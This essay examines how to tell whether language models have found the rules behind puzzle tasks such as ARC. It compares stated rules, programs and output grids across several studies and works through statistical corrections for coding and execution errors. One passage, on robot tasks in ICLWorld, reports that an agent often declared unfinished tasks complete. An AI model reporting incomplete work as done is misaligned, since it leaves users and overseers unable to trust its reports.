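To check the judge, two people graded 99 of the explanations. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.795 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.79 between the judge and each person. The judge therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was among the worst models at stating the rules itself, which suggests that a model can grade explanations of rules it could not have found, as long as it has the correct answer.

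However, the grading was fairly lenient. The correct rules given to the judge described only the structure, for instance that class controls one property of the weapon and role controls another. An explanation could earn full marks without saying which class needs which size, which a program would need to specify in order to work. The good result on 99 explanations also may not hold for ARC, where deciding whether a rule is intended, unintended or incorrect is harder because the judge has to check the sentence against the example grids.

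### Words against code

In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) argue for using code. Their 200 grid puzzles represent real things and events, such as melting ice or candles burning on a cake. Their system proposes ideas in words but carries them out as programs, because they think rules written in words are often ambiguous or internally inconsistent.

The ambiguity of rules written in words is a good reason to use code for solving puzzles, but it matters less when a grader only needs to identify the idea. In the ConceptARC study with text input and Python, about 1% of o3's rules, 2% of Gemini's and 7% of Claude's were missing or too unclear to classify. The rules that graders could classify may still have had gaps, such as how to treat ties, that the graders did not need to resolve.

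Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that code suits some rules badly. In one of their puzzles, the solver must colour a cat's eyes, ears and tail red. This rule is easy to state in words, but a program would need to recognise these parts in cats of different shapes. Because of such puzzles, they asked the models for output grids instead of programs.

Words can also reveal how a model interprets a puzzle. Chen and colleagues describe a puzzle where "rotate the pointer on the right dial by 90°" and "rotate the hour hand by 90°" both fit every example. The same program could implement either rule, but only the second wording shows that its writer recognised a clock.

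However, a solver can easily write "colour the ears red" without being able to tell which cells are the ears. Chen and colleagues asked human participants to solve each puzzle and describe what it represented. Correct descriptions correlated only moderately with correct grids (0.39). One of the researchers graded all 1,659 responses, so there is no measure of agreement between graders.

If an evaluator asks for both a sentence and a program, whoever grades the sentence should not know whether the program worked. Otherwise, the grader may read a vague sentence generously when the program succeeded and harshly when it failed, and the two answers would no longer be independent evidence.

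## Asking the model to use the rule

A rule stated in words needs a grader. An evaluator can avoid needing either a grader or code by asking the model to use its rule. For the rule "keep the numbers greater than the first one", the model could give the output for [5,3,8], judge whether [5,3,8] gives [5,8], correct that faulty pair, or find a list that produces [8]. A computer can score all of these answers.

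Instead of programming, these tasks demand accurate execution. Suppose a model has the right rule for a ten-by-ten grid and fills in each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of a perfect grid is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

The model would fail almost two-thirds of the puzzles whose rules it had found, while a correct program would fill in the same hundred cells without error. Mistakes in carrying out a rule can therefore confound tests that ask the model to apply it, just as coding ability confounds tests that ask for a program.

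### GPT-4 and its own rules

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues tested separately whether GPT-4 could find a rule and whether it could apply one. GPT-4 proposed five rules at a time, an interpreter tried them on the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one. This process ran for up to three rounds. Then either the interpreter or GPT-4 applied the final rules to new inputs.

Besides List Functions and the five-by-five ARC puzzles, called MiniARC, the tests included ACRE, in which the model works out which objects switch on a machine, and MiniSCAN, in which it translates commands in an invented language. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct outputs, then the percentage of tasks with every output correct. The last column shows GPT-4's results when it answered without stating a rule.

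| Task set | Interpreter applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule | GPT-4 answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 | 64.0 / 28.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 61.7 / 0.0 |
| List Functions | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 | 65.1 / 39.6 |
| MiniARC | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 | 33.1 / 13.8 |

The fall from 85% to zero on MiniSCAN overstates the failure, because a task counted only if all ten outputs were right. GPT-4 still got 67.6% of the individual outputs right. If errors were independent, it would complete only about 2% of the tasks at that rate ($0.676^{10}\approx 0.02$). Asking the model to think step by step did not help, and neither did taking the most common of five answers.

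Qiu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not understand its own rules, although they add that nobody should expect a language model to match an interpreter. Poor execution explains the MiniSCAN result at least as well. The rules were mostly right, since the interpreter produced 93.3% of the outputs correctly from them, but applying them meant keeping track of nested commands. The ARC experiment in *Hypothesis Search* also supports this explanation, because GPT-4 solved only 19% of the puzzles when it was given a human-written rule and had to produce the grid without code.

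Mistranslation can't explain the MiniSCAN gap, because a parser ran those rules directly. For lists and grids, GPT-4 had to translate its English rules into Python, and Qiu and colleagues checked the translations only by inspection. But they also tested GPT-4 writing its rules in Python from the start. It completed 65.6% of the list tasks and 13.8% of the grid tasks that way, compared with 61.2% and 14.6% with English rules, so the translation step made little difference. On lists, having GPT-4 apply its rules itself lowered its score more than having it translate them into code.

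GPT-4's direct answers on MiniARC were right 33.1% of the time, while the rules it stated gave the right answer only 18.7% of the time, even when a computer ran them. GPT-4 must have produced some correct grids without using the rule it would have stated. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it may have matched visual patterns instead, so a correct output is weak evidence that a model could state or code the rule behind it.

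The researchers also tested lists longer than those in the examples. Accuracy dropped considerably when GPT-4 answered directly, and less when a computer applied the rule. Difficulty carrying out the rule would produce this difference, because a longer list adds steps without changing the rule. GPT-4 may also have relied on patterns that held only for short lists.

### Correct grids and wrong programs

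In the string-to-grid task, Xu and colleagues also compared programs with direct outputs. The models saw all sixteen examples before writing a program, but only eight before writing an unseen grid directly. The table shows the results for two of the layouts. The third column shows the percentage of the sixteen outputs that the programs got right, and the last column shows the score that also rewards compact programs.

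| Model and layout | Direct grids right | Program outputs right | Program score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning, Horizontal | 100% | 78% | 64.5 |
| QwQ-Plus, Horizontal | 70% | 54% | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-reasoning, Horizontal | 77% | 66% | 31.0 |
| Qwen-Max, Horizontal | 100% | 47% | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning, Random | 30% | 61% | 0.0 |
| QwQ-Plus, Random | 0% | 43% | 0.0 |
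| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-reasoning, Random | 10% | 66% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Max, Random | 0% | 8% | 0.0 |

All four models did better without code on Horizontal. They did better with code on Random, probably because a program could list the examples, whereas the direct test asked for a grid the model had not seen. The models had more examples when they wrote programs, so that difference can't easily explain why their Horizontal programs were poor. A cleaner comparison would still use the same examples and test inputs for both methods.

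On Horizontal, Qwen-Max averaged 8.53 errors per program and scored 46.67, which is exactly what 14 perfect programs and 16 programs that failed on all 16 inputs would give. A single wrong pattern for one letter would make only eight grids wrong. To fail on all 16, a program would need a more general fault, such as rows in the wrong order, a badly formatted grid, or wrong patterns for both values of a letter.

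The first two faults could easily be coding errors by a model that had found the rule, and Qwen-Max's perfect direct grids make this more plausible. Qwen-Max's near-perfect accuracy in the translation check makes a habitual formatting mistake less likely, but that check covered only the Random layout. Xu and colleagues do not report what was wrong with the 16 or so failed programs, though reading them would probably settle the question.

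They report that direct accuracy and program scores were not significantly correlated, but give no test statistic. Within one layout they had only four models, too few for a rank correlation to be significant, because a result as extreme as identical rankings would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Across all six layouts they tried, the published averages have a correlation of about 0.64, but this drops to about 0.15 without Horizontal, the easiest layout by both measures. The data are therefore too limited to show that producing outputs and writing programs are unrelated abilities, though they do show that a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

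### Five uses of one ARC rule

A person who can explain a rule can usually recognise when someone breaks it, so teachers can infer a good deal about a student's understanding from a few correct answers. Mancoridis and colleagues argued in 2025 that this inference fails for language models if they misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. They coined the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the usual test questions correctly but fails closely related questions that a person with the same answers would get right. They asked models to define a concept, then classify examples of it, generate new ones and edit faulty ones.

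Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted this design to the 400 puzzles in ARC's public training set. For each puzzle they used one program that generates new examples and another, the verifier, that computes the correct output for any input. They tested five uses of the rule:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that implements the rule.
- **Classification:** decide whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with all five judgements correct.
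- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a faulty pair without changing more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
- **Inversion:** find an input that would produce a given output.

Each model started every test in a new session and saw the same examples each time. Beger and colleagues ran everything twice, mostly with low reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of puzzles passed. "All five" is their main measure, full-task accuracy. It leaves out the ordinary output grid.

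| Model | Output grid | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |

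Full-task accuracy was 25 to 52 percentage points below accuracy on output grids, and the models' ranking also depended on the format. Kimi produced the fewest correct grids, trailing Claude by 24 points, but its programs passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax's and almost as often as Claude's.

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each test 80% of the time, independently, passes all five only 33% of the time. Every model's actual figure was 7 to 19 points higher than the product of its five separate accuracies, because puzzles that were easy in one test tended to be easy in the others.

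Beger and colleagues tried to measure how much of the drop comes from using different formats. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and repeated each test ten times. Running each of the five tests once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and running a single test five times did so in 20.2%. Without Generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Varying the format therefore exposed failures only slightly more often than repeating one test, and most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability.

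Familiarity with the puzzles also matters, because developers have reportedly trained some models on the ARC training set. Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles by hand, called P-ARC, and the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Claude produced 64% of the output grids correctly but wrote correct programs for only 25% of the puzzles.

### How much of the Definition score is coding

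Definition is the only one of the five tests that requires code, and Beger and colleagues considered whether programming problems lowered its scores. On the ARC puzzles, 0.5% to 1.2% of the programs from four of the models failed to load, compared with 3.6% of MiniMax's. MiniMax's failure rate rose to 25% on P-ARC, mainly because the model mixed ordinary text or mangled code into its programs.

Of the failed programs for the ARC puzzles, 4% did not load, 12% loaded but failed only by crashing, and 84% returned at least one wrong grid. On P-ARC the shares were 6%, 9% and 85%. Crashes made up 22.5% of Kimi's failures on ARC and 1.9% of GPT-5.4's. Averaged over the five models, programs that did not load or only crashed lowered the Definition score on ARC by about five points.

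Beger and colleagues conclude that most failures came from formalizing the wrong rule. But they counted every program that returned a wrong grid as a rule failure, so their figures don't establish this. A program that implements the right rule with a misplaced index, or with `>=` in place of `>`, can also run and return a wrong grid. The figures therefore rule out broken syntax as a major cause but give little evidence about coding errors in programs that run. A translation check would be more informative, and it would be easy to run on P-ARC because the published puzzles include a statement of each rule in words.

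Some programs may also have failed because of how the evaluator extended the rule. In one puzzle, every example is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, whose position determines the row's colour. An older generator makes wider grids and divides each row into three regions. A program written for three columns would fail on these grids, although the examples show no such regions. Beger and colleagues had good reason to use a narrower set of generators for their main results. When they tested the programs on examples from the older set, Definition accuracy fell to roughly 3%.

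### When a model contradicts its own program

Because Definition produces a working program, Beger and colleagues could compare that program with the model's answers in the other tests. Programs that passed a puzzle's own training and test examples agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. Beger and colleagues call this direct evidence of a failure like Potemkin understanding, because the models contradicted rules they had formalized correctly.

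The 21.1% agreement is much less surprising than it sounds. Suppose a model writes a correct program for the list rule but accepts the claim that [5,3,8] gives [5,8]. The program returns [8], which contradicts the model's answer. A correct program would contradict almost every wrong answer, whatever caused the mistake. Agreement was above zero partly because a program could pass the puzzle's few examples and still be wrong on other inputs.

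The error rates are more informative. On the ARC puzzles for which a model had written such a program, it still got 16% of its answers wrong in Generation, 10% in Inversion, and 7% of its single judgements in Classification. On P-ARC the rates were 40%, 30% and 19%, though from far fewer cases. So a model that had coded a rule usually, but by no means always, used it correctly.

These mistakes may be errors in applying the rule. Each test also ran in a new session, so the model had to find the rule again and may have settled on a different one. The same group's ConceptARC study found that a model's stated rule often varied in quality between runs. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator could give the model its own correct program and ask it to classify or generate examples by that rule. Any remaining mistakes would come from misreading the program or misapplying the rule.

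Agreement on a wrong answer reveals more about which rule the model followed. When GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer in Inversion, its program agreed with that answer 65% of the time, and Gemini's program did so 73% of the time. In most of these mistakes, the model proposed an input that its program turned into the required output but the verifier did not. The answer and the program came from separate sessions, so unrelated slips would rarely match this way. More likely, the model followed the same rule both times, and that rule differed from the official one on unusual inputs. Claude's program agreed with its wrong answers only 22% of the time, so its errors in Inversion look more like slips or a change of rule.

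### Why the formats are hard to compare

Definition was the hardest test for all five models on P-ARC and for two of them on ARC, where the other three did worst in Classification. Inversion was the easiest for every model on both sets. Beger and colleagues warn that the tests differ in how much they check, so the low Definition scores aren't clear evidence that writing code was the problem. A program has to be right on the puzzle's own examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 new ones, while an Inversion answer has to be right only once. If a model's rule holds for 99% of inputs, its program has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent checks ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$), but a 99% chance of passing one.

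When GPT-5.4 was given ten fresh versions of the tests for the 20 puzzles it had passed, it failed at least once on 15 of them. Its programs never failed, even on up to 10,000 further inputs, but Beger and colleagues kept the original programs and only gave them more inputs. In the other tests, GPT-5.4 had to produce new answers and could make a mistake each time.

Working backwards can also be easier than applying a rule. Given [8,9], a model that knows the list rule can put a smaller number in front and answer [7,8,9]. A model that wrongly believes the rule is "drop the first number" would give the same answer and pass. In Generation, the model chooses its own input, and Beger and colleagues noticed that in both tests models often picked the simplest examples they could. Applying a rule to a simple example takes little work and may not reveal that the model has the wrong rule.

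In Classification, the result depends on which faulty pairs the evaluator chooses. Some contained wrong answers that people had given, and these were generally the hardest to reject. On P-ARC, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of them, whereas GPT-5.4 never accepted a pair in which the researchers had only changed the colour of a few cells. A model could also pass 19% of the ARC puzzles by calling every pair invalid. On P-ARC, this strategy would have scored 16%, above MiniMax's 14% and slightly below Gemini's 19%.

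An evaluator could compare code with other formats by checking each on the same inputs. If Definition requires a program that is right on ten new grids, the model should also have to produce those ten grids directly. The remaining gap would then reflect coding and execution rather than the amount of checking.

### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Execution becomes an even larger obstacle when the model has to act. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that take actions on their own, on 160 tasks operating computer programs or a simulated robot. Each task has one goal and three versions of a rule. In a music library, for example, the agent might have to put song titles in capitals or lower case, or capitalize only the last letter. The agent either gets the rule as text or has to infer it from a video of someone applying it.

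Before the agent acted, Liu and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of the session, so the answer could not affect its later actions. On a subset of 54 tasks, with rules shown on video, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the computer questions and 98.0% of the robot questions correctly, but succeeded on only 57.7% and 19.6% of the matching runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but succeeded on 5.9% of the matching runs.

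Answering such a question is easier than stating a rule, because the correct rule is among the options. But GPT-6 Astra also did no better with the rule supplied as text than with video. On one version of the rules, it succeeded on 67.6% of the computer tasks with text and 75.7% with video. On the robot tasks, it succeeded on 11.8% with text and 17.6% with video. If finding the rule had been the main difficulty, it should have done clearly better with text. Without any rule, it succeeded on only 5.4% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks, so it could rarely succeed by guessing.

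In the robot tasks, agents could fail even after identifying the rule. In one run, GPT-6 Astra knew the order in which to load four coloured blocks into a box. The first block did not settle into place, and the agent repeatedly tried to grasp it again before giving up. Across all the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared an unfinished task complete, which suggests that it had misread the camera images.

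The causes of failure on the computer tasks are less clear. In most of these tasks, the rule governs only one part of a longer job, so an agent can apply the rule correctly and fail elsewhere. Across all the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned partial credit for applying the rule in 27% of its failed runs. In the other failed runs, the agent could have failed before reaching that part, or it could have ignored the rule.

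The models' habits may also have interfered with following the rules. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 48.6% of the computer tasks under each of two versions of the rules and on 75.7% under the third, although the goals were the same. It succeeded on only 37.8% of the tasks under all three versions. In the number game 2048, the agents followed a rule to maximize their score far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. Both rules apply to the same game, so difficulty with the controls is unlikely to explain the gap. A rule can be harder to follow when it conflicts with what a model would do anyway, although keeping a tile in a corner may also take more planning.

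Agents can also succeed without learning the rule. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker agents succeeded 84.6% of the time when the test repeated the situation in the video, but 46.2% of the time when Liu and colleagues changed the items. Much of the agents' success in the repeated situation had come from copying the demonstrated actions. This is similar to writing a program that enumerates cases, and testing on new inputs can detect both.

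### What agreement and disagreement can show

Suppose a model writes a correct program for an ARC puzzle but produces a wrong grid in a second session. If the program also works on new inputs that distinguish the rule from similar ones, the model found the rule at least once. The wrong grid then suggests that the model applied the rule poorly or used a different one in the second session, and weak coding can't explain it.

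A model that gives the correct grid but writes a wrong program may have made a coding error, or it may have reached the grid without a general rule. Correct grids on several carefully chosen inputs are stronger evidence of a coding error. For the list rule, the inputs should include lists in which the first number appears again.

Correct answers in both formats are strong evidence that the model found the rule, since coding and execution call for different skills. The evidence is weaker if the same shortcut works in both formats, as when every test input resembles an example. If both answers are wrong in unrelated ways, the model may have found no rule, or it may have found the right one but made separate errors in coding and executing it.

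An evaluator can measure the execution problem the same way as the coding problem, by supplying the rule in words and asking only for outputs. GPT-4 scored 19% on ARC when tested this way, so its wrong grids were weak evidence about which rules it had found. An evaluator would need to test a current model separately, on grids the same size as those in the test.

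## Estimating how much failure is due to coding

A translation rate alone doesn't show how many failures come from coding. If a model correctly codes 80% of the rules it receives in words and passes 40% of tasks when given only examples, it may have found the rule in half the tasks. That estimate assumes the model codes its own rules as reliably as the evaluator's and never passes a task without finding the rule.

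### From pass rates to rules found

Let $s$ be the share of tasks that the model passes when it writes programs from examples, $u$ the share of rules it finds, and $t$ the translation rate. Let $g$ be its pass rate on tasks whose rule it has not found. This rate can be above zero because a program may enumerate the examples or follow a wrong rule that passes the tests.

The model finds the rule in a share $u$ of the tasks and codes it correctly in a fraction $t$ of those. In the remaining $1-u$, it passes at the rate $g$. Adding the two gives

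$$s=ut+(1-u)g,$$

and solving for $u$ gives

$$u=\frac{s-g}{t-g}.$$

The share of all failures in which the model found the rule but miscoded it is then

$$c=\frac{u(1-t)}{1-s}.$$

Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks, correctly codes 80% of the rules it is given, and never passes a task without finding its rule. By the formula, it found 75% of the rules, and 37.5% of its failures were coding errors.

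Epidemiologists have used the same equation since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it as a correction for imperfect medical tests. A test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are sick. Finding the rule corresponds to being sick, and passing to a positive result. The translation rate is the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags), and $1-g$ is its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

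The denominator $t-g$ is Youden's J, a measure of test quality. If it is close to 1, a pass is good evidence that the model found the rule. If it is close to 0, the model passes about as often without the rule as with it, and the score contains almost no information about $u$.

Measuring $g$ is hard because evaluators can't use a more reliable test to check whether a model found a rule, as medical researchers often can to establish who is healthy. One option is to have the model state its rule and count how often it passes when the stated rule is wrong. Beger and colleagues' ConceptARC results allow this calculation for output grids. With text input and Python available, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples on about 65 puzzles, yet it produced the right grid for 23 of them, or 35%. This probably overestimates $g$, since o3 may sometimes have followed a better rule than the one it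 wrote down. For programs that must pass on many new inputs, $g$ should be much lower.

The formula also treats each rule as either found or not found, which simplifies cases where a model gets a rule almost right. The assumption most likely to fail is the one about the translation rate.

### GPT-4's results as a worked example

The estimates below are arithmetic on the results of *Hypothesis Search*, which did not use this formula. GPT-4 had written a correct rule for 49 of 100 ARC puzzles, and it coded 33 of them. With $s=0.33$, $t=33/49$ and $g=0$,

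$$u=\frac{0.33}{33/49}=0.49.$$

The answer must be right because $t$ comes from the same 49 puzzles. It confirms the algebra but adds nothing to what the annotators already knew. In 16 of the 67 failures (24%), GPT-4 had found the rule but could not code it.

Most evaluators won't have anyone read 64 candidate rules for each puzzle. They would have to use the translation rate for the whole set, which was 45% with human-written rules. The formula then gives

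$$u=\frac{0.33}{0.45}\approx 0.73,$$

far above the 49 puzzles for which annotators found a correct rule. The estimated share of failures due to coding rises from 24% to 60%.

The estimate is wrong because $t$ has to be the translation rate for the rules that the model found. Rules that are hard to find may also be hard to code. An irregular shape, for example, is difficult both to spot and to describe to a computer. If GPT-4 could code 33 of the 49 rules it found, and 45 of all 100, it could code only 12 of the other 51. This split is rough, because the 45 came from human-written descriptions, some of them vague, and the 33 came from GPT-4's own. Including the rules GPT-4 didn't find and using vague descriptions both lower the overall translation rate, so dividing by that rate makes $u$ too high.

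In an earlier run on 40 puzzles, an older version of GPT-4 scored 37.5% with correct rules selected from its own candidates and 37.5% with human-written rules. Dividing the first score by the second gives 100%, which would imply that GPT-4 had found every rule. Yet the researchers mention only 21 puzzles, apparently from the same 40, for which it had written a correct rule.

Tidy descriptions from the evaluator can also cause the opposite error, making $t$ too high and $u$ too low. An evaluator can reduce both errors by asking the model to state its rules, selecting the correct ones, and measuring the translation rate on those.

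Ignoring $g$ causes a smaller error in this experiment. Of the 30 puzzles that GPT-4 solved from its condensed rules, two had no correct candidate, which makes $g$ about 4% (2 of 51) and $t$ about 57% (28 of 49). Setting $g$ to zero would raise the estimate of $u$ from 0.49 to 0.53.

### A bound that does not require independence

An evaluator who cannot measure $t$ on the right rules can still establish a minimum. Suppose a model codes 45 of 100 supplied rules and passes 30 of the same 100 tasks from examples. Even if all 30 passes are among the 45 tasks it could code, 15 tasks remain on which it coded the supplied rule but failed from the examples. In general,

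$$P(\text{codes the supplied rule and fails from examples})\geq t-s.$$

This holds however closely the difficulty of finding a rule is related to the difficulty of coding it.

GPT-4 solved 45% of the puzzles with human-written rules and 30% with its own condensed rules. At least 15 of its 70 failures with its own rules therefore came from not finding the rule or not formulating it precisely. The cause of the remaining failures, at most 55, is undetermined. GPT-4 also failed those puzzles when given the human-written rule, so it may have missed the rule, been unable to code it, or both.

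The bound applies to the test as a whole, not to individual puzzles. A model that can code a rule only half the time may pass the check and then fail when working from examples, even though it found the rule. Across many tasks, these cases should roughly cancel out if the model gets the same number of attempts in both conditions. GPT-4 got up to eight times as many programs per puzzle when it worked from its condensed rules, which favored its score from examples. With equal attempts, the difference would probably have been larger than 15.

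For GPT-4, the annotators' reading of the candidate rules shows how cautious the bound is. Of the 70 failures, 49 were on puzzles for which GPT-4 had written no correct candidate. It had written one for the other 21, but sometimes dropped it when condensing the list. So at most 30% of the failures were cases in which GPT-4 had the rule and failed only because of coding.

### Comparing results task by task

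The two pass rates leave open which tasks the model passed. An evaluator who runs both conditions on the same tasks can sort each task into a two-by-two table:

| | Passes from examples | Fails from examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Codes the supplied rule** | Finds and codes the rule, or passes by luck | Probably did not find the rule |
| **Fails with the supplied rule** | Poor description, unstable coding or a lucky pass | Undetermined |

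Totals of 45 and 30 fit very different tables. If the 30 puzzles GPT-4 solved in one condition were all among the 45 it solved in the other, the top right cell holds 15 puzzles and the bottom right 55. At the other extreme, the two sets of solved puzzles don't overlap, and the top right cell holds 45 puzzles and the bottom right 25. *Hypothesis Search* does not report results for each puzzle, so the true table is unknown.

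McNemar's test uses such a table to check whether supplying the rule made a real difference. It ignores tasks with the same result in both conditions. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that the model passed only with the rule supplied, and $c'$ the number it passed only from examples. If supplying the rule had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to fall in either group. The usual statistic is

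$$\frac{(b-c')^2}{b+c'},$$

and for small numbers one can calculate the probability exactly, as for coin tosses. With $b=15$ and $c'=0$, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. With $b=45$ and $c'=30$, it would arise about one time in ten. Both tables have the same pass rates of 45% and 30%.

Beger and colleagues used this test in the ConceptARC study to compare stated rules with output grids. When o3 was given images and could use Python, it stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid, by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 15.5). The published percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong on 94 of the 480 tasks, and got the grid right without stating the intended rule on 42. The two measures therefore disagreed on 136 tasks, although their totals differ by only 52.

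Some disagreement would appear even if the evaluator ran the same test twice. In Beger and colleagues' PotARCin study, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. Its result changed on a fifth of the puzzles, which an evaluator could not have seen from the totals alone. Running each condition at least twice shows how much of the disagreement between conditions is ordinary variation between runs.

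Using paired ratings, where possible, is usually better than correcting two totals. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to a difference between two test conditions, which reduced it from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. This was closer to the main rater's 7.0 points, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to show which condition did better. The study recommends the correction when paired ratings are unavailable or too expensive.

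### What a small check can exclude

A perfect result in a small check is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model miscodes a fraction $r$ of rules, the chance that it makes no mistake in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no errors in 30 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. Beger and colleagues used a slightly more conservative interval for GPT-5.4's mistakes in judging faulty grid pairs. With no mistakes in 14, 42 and 64 trials, their upper limits were 21.5%, 8.4% and 5.7%. An evaluator would need about 150 rules without an error to exclude a coding failure rate above 2%.

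Each trial has to be a rule, not a single output, because the outputs of one program are not independent. The formula also needs $s$ and $t$ in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a mismatch of units in its correction of results from an automatic checker for customer-service conversations. Its measure of sensitivity counted types of defect, but the formula required a count of single turns of conversation, so the paper treats the corrected figures only as an order of magnitude.

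A score of zero from examples also doesn't rule out that the model found many of the rules. If a model passes none of 30 tasks, its long-run pass rate could still be nearly 10%. With a translation rate of 20% and $g=0$, it could then have found almost half the rules.

Errors in the pass rates produce larger errors in $u$ because the formula divides by $t-g$. If $t-g$ is 0.9, an error of five percentage points in $s$ changes $u$ by about six points, but if $t-g$ is 0.2, the same error changes $u$ by 25 points. The translation rate is also uncertain, since GPT-4's 33 correct programs out of 49 are compatible with a long-run rate between about 53% and 79%. An evaluator who applied that rate to a new set of puzzles with a score of 33% could put $u$ anywhere from 0.42 to 0.62, even if the new score were exact.

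Measuring the translation rate on one model and using it for another is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from borrowed rates grows as $1/J$, where $J$ is Youden's J. In one example, a language model graded other models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. With shared rates, one comparison on these questions made the more accurate model appear worse, with high confidence. Coding ability varies at least as much between models, so the translation rate needs to be measured separately for each one.

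Checks on very few cases can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for a set of film recommendations was estimated from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In a rule test, $u$ above 1 means the model did better from examples than with the rules supplied. An evaluator should treat this as a sign of a possible problem with the descriptions, the number of attempts or the sample size, rather than round the estimate down to 100%.

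A bootstrap can carry all this uncertainty into the final estimate. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the test, with replacement, recalculates $s$, $t$, $g$ and $u$, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for $u$. Keeping each task's results together in the draw makes the interval reflect the link between finding and coding. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar method with 10,000 repetitions, but its results still relied on the assumption that the grader was equally reliable across all 65,704 pairs of comments. A bootstrap measures sampling error and cannot correct a translation rate estimated from the wrong rules.

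### Graded scores

These formulas apply to tests that a model either passes or fails, not to graded scores such as $C(P)$, which rewards compact programs in the string-to-grid task. A model can earn part of the score by finding part of a rule, so we can't divide the tasks into those where it found the rule and those where it didn't. An average of 50 might come from perfect scores on half the tasks or from mediocre programs on all of them. Combining $C(P)$ from the original test with accuracy from the translation check would also be a mistake, because only $C(P)$ penalizes enumeration.

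An evaluator can turn a graded score into a pass rate by choosing a threshold, such as a $C(P)$ of at least 90, before looking at the results. The same threshold must apply in both conditions. The formula then estimates how often the model found a rule that could produce such a compact program.

### Crossing the rule with the answer format

A translation check varies only whether the model receives the rule. To see whether writing code is the obstacle, the evaluator should also vary the answer format. This gives four conditions, in which the model either infers the rule or receives it in words, and answers either with a program or with outputs. All four should use the same tasks and test inputs, the same number of attempts and a new session each time.

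*Hypothesis Search* comes close to this design. Before any execution feedback, supplying a human-written rule raised GPT-4's score on programs from 23% to 38%, but its score on output grids only from 17% to 19%. For the grids, the formula gives $u=0.17/0.19\approx0.89$, which is again much too high. The few puzzles whose rules GPT-4 could apply without writing a program were probably also those with the easiest rules.

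PotARCin covers only the half of the design in which the model infers the rule. On the 50 new puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 64% of the output grids correctly but only 25% of the programs. If it found the rule for every puzzle with a correct grid, a translation rate of 39% would explain the gap. If its translation rate were 90%, the share of rules found would be 28% by the formula, and many of its correct grids would need another explanation, such as a rule that worked on one test grid but not in general. A translation check would show which is closer to the truth.

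In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to the other results for the same model.

| Program from examples | Program from supplied rule | Output from examples | Output from supplied rule | Likely explanation | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | High | The model often misses the rule | The program score as evidence of weak rule induction, with the translation rate |
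| Low | Low | High | High | The model struggles to code the rule | The output score as the better guide to rule induction |
| High | High | Low | Low | The model struggles to carry out the rule without code | The program score as the better guide |
| Low | High | High | High | Finding and coding together are too much, or the outputs come from a shortcut | Both scores, plus results on inputs that expose shortcuts |
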